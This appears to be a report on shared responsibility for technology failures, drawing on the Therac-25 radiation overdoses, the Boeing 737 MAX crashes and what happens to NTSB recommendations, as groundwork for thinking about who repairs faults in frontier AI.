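# Shared Responsibility in Technology Failures: What Led to Repair, and What It Suggests for Frontier AI

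## What it means for responsibility to be spread across many parties

Few organisations build or run a modern technical system alone. An aircraft maker buys parts and software from suppliers, sells the finished aircraft to airlines and answers to a regulator. A web service may run on another company's computers and on free code that volunteers maintain. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is similar. One company (the developer) trains a model, another (the deployer) often runs a service built on it, and somebody else (the user) uses that service. When such a system fails, both the causes and the power to fix it often lie with several of these parties. Philosophers, lawyers and accident investigators have written a good deal about whom to blame in these cases, but who ends up repairing the fault, and why, is a separate and more practical question.

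The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one of the cases in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014), is a fair example of responsibility spread across many parties. In April 2010 a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico exploded, killing 11 workers, and the well released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had done the cementing. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by all three. The federal agency that regulated the drilling was also responsible for promoting it, and had granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations. BP and its contractors could blame each other, and all three companies could blame the regulator for letting them continue.

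In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this situation the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, he writes, that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the results". In 2012, the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues defined the problem more narrowly, as a gap in responsibility where a group can fairly be held responsible for a harm but no single member clearly can. A better investigation will find culprits who are merely hidden in a crowd, but this kind of gap can remain after investigators have identified everyone involved.

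In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that investigators usually stop looking for responsible individuals too early. He holds a person responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was one of its causes and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. People in organisations can deny being a cause by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson replies that the same excuse would clear that other person, and the next, until nobody is responsible for something that somebody plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. By this test, if two managers approve a shortcut that needed only one approval, both are causes of it.

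He is equally strict about ignorance. An executive is responsible if she should have known that pressure to finish quickly makes crews likely to skip procedures, even if she did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular one. Describing the outcome narrowly also helps identify who is responsible. Perhaps no one person caused the damage to the Gulf, but identifiable people failed to take the usual precautions at the well.

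Even so, Thompson concedes that after every individual's fault is counted and every sanction applied, the total still falls short of the harm. Philosophers disagree about whether this shortfall is ever a true void, in which the group is responsible but every member is blameless. *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* asks whether a committee could have a voting procedure, and a combination of votes, that leaves no member open to moral criticism. Some philosophers use such voids to argue that companies must bear responsibility in their own right. Thompson accepts fining companies but objects to holding *only* companies responsible, because that either blames all their members equally or excuses them all.

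His cases at least involve organizations with offices and job titles, whereas separate firms have no common organizational chart. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* notes that the networks behind automated cars often have no clear hierarchy, so it is hard to say in advance who is in command. But *Diffused responsibility*, which discusses AI systems that help doctors make decisions, argues that gaps in responsibility arise when people manage the sharing badly, and that sharing does not make them inevitable. If so, much depends on the procedures for managing shared responsibility.

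### Blame and repair

Responsibility can look backward or forward. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who must explain something that has already gone wrong, who deserves blame, and who is liable to pay. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to bring something about, such as preventing or repairing a failure. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* notes that the problem of many hands arises in both cases, when nobody answers for a harm and when none of the parties needed for a task takes it up. People regularly confuse the two kinds of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that they often mistake responsibility for liability, and that asking only who must compensate leaves out much of what matters.

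Deciding who was to blame does not always settle who will fix the fault, because they may be different people. Thompson points out that those who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to correct it, while those with the power may not have known about it. Some of the designers will have left. A court can also end a dispute by ordering one party to pay the other while the faulty product stays on sale.

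It can also be settled who must repair the harm and prevent a repeat before it is settled who was to blame. After the Gulf spill, the government put BP in charge of the clean-up and of compensating victims. In the same year it split the drilling regulator into three parts, so that one body no longer both promoted and policed the industry. Four years later, investigations and lawsuits had still not fully established which companies and individuals were responsible.

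Building on this, Thompson proposes that an independent inquiry separate individual errors from structural defects, and that named overseers then monitor the structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if it fails again. He admits the irony that this involves even more people. He also notes that overseers must know the organisation well yet stay independent of it, which is difficult because the best knowledge tends to come from friends on the inside.

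But Thompson does not think an inquiry can skip looking back altogether, and the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a strong example. It deliberately did not name individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have blown the commission apart. Thompson argues that this weakened its recommendations. The report described information that "was not shared" without identifying who had failed to share it, so a reformer could not tell which offices to redesign. So a duty to repair does not have to wait for a verdict on blame, but it probably requires a decent account of who did what. Thompson calls his cases illustrative sketches, and they support his argument about design more than they test it.

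### Nissenbaum's four barriers and the Therac-25

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who writes about computing, argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. She considered people accountable when they step forward to answer for harms they are to blame for. She described four barriers to this, using a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 as an illustration. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the barriers and extends them to machine learning.

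Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and attributed three deaths to the overdoses. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a University of Texas teaching case, mistakenly gives the number of accidents, six, as the number of deaths.

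The best-understood accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. The machine treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, which needed a beam current about a hundred times greater. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" when she meant "e", noticed, and corrected the entry within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software missed it, so the beam kept its X-ray settings while the machine moved its other equipment into position for electrons. The patient, who died five months later, was due 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose he received at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, in less than a second. The console reported an underdose and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator, who was used to the machine pausing for trivial reasons, pressed the key to proceed.

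Nissenbaum's first barrier to accountability is "many hands", which works at four levels. Companies make software without any one person making all the decisions, different groups write different modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware and software interact, so a fault in one can look like a fault in the other. All four were present in the Therac-25 accidents. AECL had adapted the machine's code from an older machine it had developed with a French company, CGR, and had borrowed routines from a second joint machine, apparently without its quality assurance manager knowing. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers suspected a faulty switch, although they could not reproduce the fault. Leveson and Turner think software was the more likely cause.

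Hospitals were in a poor position to challenge the manufacturer. In January 1986, staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to AECL about a patient with a striped burn. AECL replied that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although a Therac-25 had overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. AECL had also told the hospital that recent changes made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The staff recorded the cause as unknown.

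The second barrier is the belief that software always has bugs, which makes an error seem like a misfortune and nobody's fault. The Therac-20, an earlier machine from AECL and CGR, shows what is wrong with this view. It contained the same coding error as the Therac-25, but independent hardware circuits stopped the beam, and users noticed only blown fuses. The error did harm in the Therac-25 because AECL had chosen to let software take over much of the work of those circuits. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded software errors.

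The third problem is that people use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the harm but intended nothing. She argues that once people have found one explanation, they tend to look less hard at the humans involved. After a second patient at Tyler received a fatal dose, the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL then told hospitals to remove the cap from the editing key and tape the switch open, which dealt with one coding error. In January 1987, a different coding error caused another patient to be overdosed at Yakima.

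Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies keep their rights in a product while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for it. The Therac-25 fits this only in part. AECL refused to give users the source code and told them that an independent evaluation "might not be possible". But several victims or their families sued, and at least two of the suits ended in settlements. The first patient sued in November 1985, four months before the Tyler accidents, but AECL did not investigate her injury at the time, and the machines stayed in use.

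Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning raises the first two barriers. Different groups choose the data, define the task, train the model, select the best version and monitor it in use, and many of them start from a model that another company trained, which is itself the work of many people. It is also harder to hold anyone responsible for errors. If developers expect a skin-cancer detector to be right 94% of the time, they can call any single wrong answer expected, and can blame a fall in overall accuracy on a "bug" when the real cause was negligence or a change in the patients. Such excuses are partly true for a statistical system, though they would have been obvious dodges in 1996. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harms back through reused models as a solvable technical problem.

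### How to tell whether a fault got repaired

Inquiries, recalls, lawsuits and stop-use orders (official bans on using a product until it meets stated conditions) are all allocation mechanisms, meaning procedures that settle who must answer for, pay for or repair a failure. Comparing them requires a standard for repair that does not depend on who was to blame. Three outcomes can serve as that standard, and the Therac-25 case includes an example of each.

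| Outcome | What to measure | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix at source: the maker or operator corrects the faulty product or process | Whether a correction exists, and the time from the first failure | AECL issued its final correction plan in July 1987, just over two years after the first overdose |
| Fix in the field: the correction reaches the copies already in use | Share of the installed base (all copies in use) with the correction by a given date | Eleven machines; full implementation came more than two years after the Tyler accidents |
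| Change of duty: a rule or standing practice makes a named party responsible for preventing a repeat | Whether the rule is in force and whom it binds; whether similar failures recur | From 1990 US law required hospitals, and no longer only manufacturers, to report device incidents |

Compensation is a separate count. It matters to the injured, but the Therac-25 settlements corrected no machine.

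The gap between a fix at source and its installation can be dangerous. When the second Yakima overdose happened, AECL had been working for months on changes in response to the Tyler accidents. Its quality assurance manager said these changes would have prevented the overdose, but the hospital did not yet have them. A fix at source can also address the wrong problem, as the altered switches at Hamilton probably did, so recurrence is worth tracking alongside dates and percentages. But serious failures are rare, so a few years without one prove little, especially when the installed base is small. When anyone may copy the software, the size of the installed base may be unknown, and any percentage is then an estimate. A change of duty is the hardest outcome to tie to one event. The 1990 reporting law came after the Therac-25 accidents, but that does not show that they led to it.

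### How the cases were chosen

Most of the evidence comes from four groups of failures: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, recalls of medical devices and vehicles, the Log4j software flaw, and outages at cloud providers. Each has a published inquiry or audit, at least three parties that contributed, and an aftermath that an outsider can trace, so it can be scored on the three outcomes. The Therac-25 accidents do not meet the first condition. Nancy Leveson's account, *Medical Devices* (1995), states that no official body investigated them and that information about how AECL developed the software is only partial. The case illustrates the barriers well, but this report does not score it.

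These conditions bias the evidence. Governments tend to order inquiries when people have died or the public is angry, so the cases over-represent failures that were already under strong pressure for repair. Little record remains of faults that a supplier and its customers corrected quietly, or of faults that nobody corrected or reported. Heavily regulated industries such as aviation also keep better records than most, which may make official orders look more effective than they would be elsewhere. The share of famous cases that ended in repair is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often repair happens in general.

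None of these cases shows what would have happened without outside pressure. A manufacturer that corrected its product after a stop-use order might have corrected it anyway to protect its sales or reputation. Investigators, regulators, customers and plaintiffs also usually pressed the same company in the same months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Dates can rule out some explanations, since a verdict that came after the repair cannot have caused it, though the fear of one might have. Documents sometimes record why a company acted when it did. Where neither dates nor documents help identify the cause, a case supports only the conclusion that a mechanism was present and repair followed.

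## How many parties contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. The model had carried its first paying passengers less than two years earlier. Three days after the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the model as safe, grounded it.

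In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight software that pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing, the FAA, a software supplier, a repair firm in Florida, an airline's mechanics and three flight crews all made decisions that contributed to the crashes.

Two inquiries reconstructed most of the parties' contributions. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined how the FAA had certified the flight controls. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traced the same decisions using some 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff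 wrote the report, and its tone is at times prosecutorial. But it rests largely on Boeing's own emails and test records, and it agrees with the panel on the main technical facts.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing built the MAX by updating a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and their different position changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. In tight turns at high speed, it was at risk of failing the FAA's handling requirements, so Boeing added MCAS. When the angle of attack (the angle at which oncoming air meets the wing) grew too large, this software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail that tips the nose up or down. At first, it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Boeing's engineers did not see the function as new, partly because the company had already put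 a version on a military tanker.

Test flights then showed that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing's programme managers approved a redesign that raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, because the stabiliser must move further at low speed to have the same effect. MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected the first movement, so the total movement could exceed 2.5 degrees.

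Boeing relied on pilots to stop any unwanted stabiliser movement. FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows a pilot one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. Under the first design, a single activation ended after about two seconds whether or not the pilot reacted, though at high speed even a small movement has a large effect. Under the second design, it could last about nine seconds, so the pilot's reaction time mattered much more.

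The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four-second figure, and pointed to a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer, even with events they expected. Test pilots know which malfunction is coming and how to respond. Boeing also had its own warning in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic".

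### How the safety analysis fell behind

Boeing's engineers analysed the effects of single and multiple failures for Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

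The engineers regarded high speed as the critical case, so they thought the low-speed change to MCAS needed no new analysis. They had also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to its normal setting after each. For the sensors, they had analysed only the worst failure, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. They already rated that combination catastrophic but extremely improbable, and adding MCAS did not seem to change the rating. A false reading from one sensor alone was much more likely, and it happened in both crashes.

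Some of Boeing's calculations were also too lenient. A failure that engineers class as "hazardous" should happen no more than about once in ten million flight hours, a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Boeing multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by 10⁻³, its figure for how often the aircraft would be flying in the relevant part of its operating range. This allowed a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the target, to pass. The panel thought that the guidance behind the 10⁻³ was meant for choosing test flights and did not justify this use. Both crashes began in an ordinary climb after take-off, outside the rare conditions that the 10⁻³ represented.

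The panel's central finding was that nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had scattered its description over several documents, many of them revised from the 737 NG's. The FAA's rules for updated aircraft encouraged piecemeal review, because they direct reviewers to each change and the areas it affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged from the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require reviewers to consider how the sensors affected MCAS. The panel recommended requiring this. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules when they decided which safety standards the MAX had to meet, so a review can comply with the rules and still miss a hazard in how two parts interact.

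### Who at Boeing and the FAA knew

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. At Boeing, the unit that did this had about 1,500 staff, and the FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the safety documents covering MCAS for its own review, then delegated that review to Boeing's unit.

Boeing's delegated staff, known as authorised representatives, knew a good deal about the hazard. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that at least four knew of the test pilot's ten-second response. In December 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings, but Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted them.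 Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, except that the pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far from its proper setting, which is roughly what happened in both crashes.

The committee found no evidence that any of this reached the FAA before the first crash. It acknowledged that not telling the FAA did not break the agency's rules in every case. Boeing's procedures also required representatives to try to settle problems internally before turning to FAA engineers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

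The managers with power over the design knew less. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign of MCAS, but later told the committee he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

Hours after that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

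Boeing had a financial interest in the contents of the manual and in how much training pilots needed. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the 737 NG. Southwest had ordered 200, with an option on 191 more. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Those present planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. Because the draft manual omitted MCAS, the FAA board that decided on training could not properly judge what pilots needed.

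The MAX case closely fits Thompson's point that knowledge and power can lie with different people. The engineers who saw the hazard could not order a redesign, while the manager who could order one and the FAA, which could have refused approval, did not have the facts. Neither Boeing, which wrote the manual, nor the FAA, which accepted its omissions, took responsibility for warning pilots. Yet the safety case depended on pilots who did not know that MCAS existed.

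Boeing partly caused this separation, so the separation doesn't mean that nobody is to blame. The House committee found five themes in its evidence: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and pilots, a culture of concealment, conflicted authorised representatives, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's managers. The panel was more cautious about motive and asked whether inadequate communication was partly responsible. Most of the documents fit both readings, but the 2013 minutes fit the committee's reading better because they record people choosing a description for its effect on the regulator.

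### The sensor, the missing alert and the Lion Air crews

The MAX was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Software from a supplier, Collins Aerospace, tied the alert to an optional display that most airlines had not bought, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing tested and approved the software in July 2015 without noticing the problem. It discovered the problem in August 2017 but planned to correct it only in 2020, and an authorised representative consented to the delay. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, while the supplier believed that Boeing had informed the airlines. The manual that Boeing gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as working.

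Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida, rebuilt Lion Air's replacement sensor in late 2017, and a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar installed it on 28 October 2018. The mechanic supplied photographs of the work, but investigators found that they were of a different aircraft. A year after the crash, the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate, citing missing records and the firm's failure to show that it had adequate equipment and qualified staff.

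On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor misread and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the stabiliser's movements or the use of the switches. The following morning, a new crew flew the same aircraft without that information. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

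Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors, meaning acts, omissions or conditions that made the accident more likely. World of Aviation reprinted the list. The second column below shows the parties closest to each factor and is not part of the original list.

| Contributing factor | Closest parties |
|---|---|
| Designers made assumptions about crew responses that followed industry guidance but proved wrong | Boeing, FAA |
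| Reviewers accepted reliance on one sensor after an incomplete review of the cockpit effects | Boeing, FAA |
| MCAS depended on a single sensor | Boeing |
| Manuals and training gave no guidance on MCAS | Boeing, FAA |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work | Boeing, Collins |
| The replacement sensor left the repair firm miscalibrated | Xtra |
| Investigators could not establish that the mechanic had tested the sensor properly | Lion Air |
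| The previous crew did not log key warnings or the procedure they had used | Lion Air |
| The final crew could not manage the warnings, repeated activations and radio traffic | Lion Air |

Investigators said the Lion Air crash might not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been absent (*Las Vegas Review-Journal*, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues*). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, interprets the list to mean that Boeing was the catalyst but not a sufficient cause.

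The contributing factors differ in how much removing each one would have achieved across the two crashes. A properly calibrated sensor would probably have saved the Lion Air flight, but it would not have helped the Ethiopian one, whose sensor failed for a different reason. Changing MCAS so that one bad reading could not set it off would very likely have prevented both crashes. The repair firm and the mechanic helped cause the Lion Air crash, but only Boeing could remove the hazard from every aircraft, either on its own initiative or because the FAA insisted.

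### Between the two crashes

In November 2018, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movements, and neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had mentioned it in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked.

In December, Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The same month, FAA staff estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. But the FAA said it lacked the data to justify a grounding, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

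Scattered knowledge explains less about the period after the first crash than about the period before it. By December the FAA had the estimate, the admission about the analysis and the power to act on both. But information was still poorly shared inside the agency. A year later its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the House committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

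### The dispute over the Ethiopian crash

Investigators never agreed on how much the Ethiopian crew contributed. In its final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause. The aircraft had no known faults and took off normally, but its left sensor then began to give false readings. MCAS triggered four times. After the second, the crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but could not move it back with the manual wheel. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

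The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) published its objections on its own website because Ethiopia's final report left them out. It agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but argued that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft. It also thought a bird had struck the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault.

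France's investigation agency, BEA, also thought the report did not adequately address crew performance, especially before MCAS first activated. MCAS operated only with the wing flaps retracted, so for a time after the sensor failed, the crew faced warnings but no nose-down commands. According to the agency's evidence, as reported by FlightGlobal, the captain and first officer barely communicated and did not discuss what was wrong. They also did not reduce thrust, so the aircraft reached an excessive speed that made it extremely hard to control by hand once MCAS activated.

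The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had noted that the force needed to turn the manual wheel rises with speed and with the stabiliser's distance from its normal setting. MCAS was the reason the crew needed the official remedy, and their failure to slow down helps to explain why it did not work for them. The panel also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the wheel's resistance, so a test there could not show how hard the wheel might be to turn.

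The harder disagreement is over how much a designer may expect of a crew. The captain was 29 and had more than 5,500 hours on 737s, but had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. The first officer had held his commercial licence for three months. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the House committee that pilots must be able to handle an unexpected emergency, but manufacturers should first build aircraft without "inadvertent traps". In 2019 the NTSB examined Boeing's original safety assessments and issued seven recommendations to the FAA, several of them about the assumptions designers make about pilots.

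Both Ethiopia and the NTSB had an interest in the answer. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines outright, and the NTSB is an agency of the United States, where Boeing builds its aircraft. The NTSB had earlier criticized the safety assessments, so simple partisanship is unlikely to explain its objections. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, on AviationPros, reports that former NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti had no doubt that MCAS played a major role, but said Ethiopia had not adequately investigated "the other half of the equation".

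BEA questioned how blame was divided and also wanted to know why the crew had acted as they did, given their training, their experience and the way the airline organised its instruction. Ethiopia's investigators did not analyse those reasons thoroughly, so the official findings gave the airline and those who oversaw its training little to act on.

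## What happens to the findings of accident inquiries

The agencies that disagreed about the Ethiopian crash could establish what happened, state the causes and recommend changes, but none of them could order anyone to make those changes. That decision belonged to other bodies, so whether findings lead to repair depends heavily on what happens after publication.

### How a no-blame inquiry works

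Under international civil aviation rules, accident investigations are meant only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB is the best-documented body that works this way. Congress set it up inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it independent in 1974, which left it free to criticise the department's agencies, including the FAA.

Investigators start by collecting wreckage, recordings, maintenance records and interviews. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, but it also invites organisations with technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to join the fact-finding. It keeps their lawyers and insurers out. The board's members then vote on a probable cause, contributing factors and recommendations.

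The NTSB addresses each recommendation to a named body, chosen from the organisations "best able to take corrective action", according to its *Safety Recommendations*. The recipient may therefore be a regulator, a manufacturer or a trade association that did little to cause the accident. This is forward-looking responsibility in Thompson's sense, because it falls on those with the power to correct a fault. The board then monitors each recommendation until it judges whether the response was acceptable and closes the recommendation.

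US law bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence. They can still use the investigators' factual records and gather their own evidence. NTSB lawyers also step into civil cases when necessary to protect investigative information, according to the agency's *FY2027 Budget Submission*.

The argument for this separation is that people who fear punishment keep quiet. A mechanic who expects to see his statement in a lawsuit has reason to say little, and so does a manufacturer whose engineers are the only people who fully understand the failed part. The argument is plausible but hard to test, partly because investigators can also get evidence by subpoena. The House committee's 737 MAX inquiry was free to assign blame, and it still obtained extensive internal records.

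An inquiry can avoid assigning blame and still name those involved. The 9/11 commission avoided naming individuals, but the NTSB states which organisation did what, without deciding who is liable.

The main objection to accident inquiries is that nobody has to act on their findings. The NTSB is "not authorized to regulate" or to start enforcement action, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The Department of Transportation has to respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it can reject them.

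### How often recipients act

For many years the NTSB's standard figure for the share of its recommendations that recipients accepted was about 82%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) puts the rate at 80.5% in 1988 and 82.2% in 2008, and it hardly changed in between. AIN's *NTSB* (2007) gives 82% as the share implemented since 1967, so the rate is probably a running total, which would hide a decade of low acceptance.

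Newer figures vary a lot depending on which recommendations are counted. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* covers recommendations the board closed that year. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) follows all 187 aviation recommendations issued from 2015 to 2019 and records their status in January 2025.

| Recommendations | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Acceptable share of the two |
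|---|---|---|---|
| All transport, closed in 2025 (NTSB) | 113 | 12 | 90% |
| Addressed to the FAA, closed in 2025 (NTSB) | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Aviation, issued 2015–2019 (Roggow) | 80 | 29 | 73% |

The 90% figure overstates the system's success because it leaves out recommendations that are still open. The board's website gives lower totals for 2025, 67 and 9, but the share is nearly the same. Roggow's method is better because it starts from all the recommendations the board issued. Of the 187 he studied, 69 were still open more than five years after the last was issued, and only 43% had been closed acceptably.

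The recommendations that closed took a median of 1,463 days, or about four years. The median will rise once the open ones close. But a recommendation can close well after the repair. In one urgent case, the board asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not quickly release. The FAA did so three days later, but the board took 129 days to close the recommendation.

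The board's backlog of open recommendations grew from 989 at the end of 2006 to 1,143 on 30 September 2025, of which 300 concerned aviation. In the year to that date, it issued 138 recommendations and closed 79 with an acceptable response.

The FAA receives more of the NTSB's aviation recommendations than anyone else. *Up in the Air*, a 2025 journalistic investigation by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, counted 187 that were still open with the agency (the match with Roggow's total is a coincidence). The NTSB considered the FAA's response unacceptable in about a third of them, and 15 were more than ten years old. Since 2000, nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA had been closed with an unacceptable response or replaced by a new one after another crash.

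Cost is a large part of the explanation. Featherston and colleagues found the word "cost" in the correspondence on 90 recommendations where the NTSB had judged the response unacceptable. Randy Babbitt, who ran the FAA from 2009 to 2011, told them that the agency must show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, whereas the NTSB can recommend whatever it sees fit. Some refusals may therefore be sound, so a 100% acceptance rate would not necessarily be a good sign.

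But people can die while a recommendation waits. In 2016, after a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on charter and similar for-hire flights. It has repeated the request five times, prompted by later accidents that killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Recorders might not have prevented those crashes, since they help mainly by revealing bad habits before an accident and causes after one.

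A safety board may close a recommendation as acceptable before the repair has been made on the equipment in use. After a seaplane crash killed ten people near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in 2022, investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail controls come apart. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring at every repair, and the board closed the recommendation in April 2026. Mechanics now have to follow the new instructions on each aircraft.

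The gap is wider for cockpit recorders. Most keep only the last two hours of sound, and in many cases they have recorded over important evidence before investigators could retrieve it. In February 2026 the FAA required newly built aircraft to keep 25 hours. According to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, much of the existing fleet is still at risk of losing recordings.

### The Washington collision

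On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. In March, before finishing its inquiry, the NTSB addressed the most immediate danger by urgently recommending the closure of a helicopter route while certain runways were in use. The Department of Transportation and the FAA promptly did so.

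The board announced the probable cause a year after the crash, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* (2026) summarises it. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not reviewed its routes regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision near the airport. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

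Other parties contributed too. The helicopter crew did not keep effective visual separation from the jet, an overloaded tower team lost track of the situation, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of errors in their altimeters.

The board listed the FAA's failure to implement the board's earlier recommendations among the factors that contributed to the fatal collision. One of those recommendations concerned ADS-B In, a system that receives position broadcasts from nearby aircraft and can warn pilots about them. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, said it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, Reuters).

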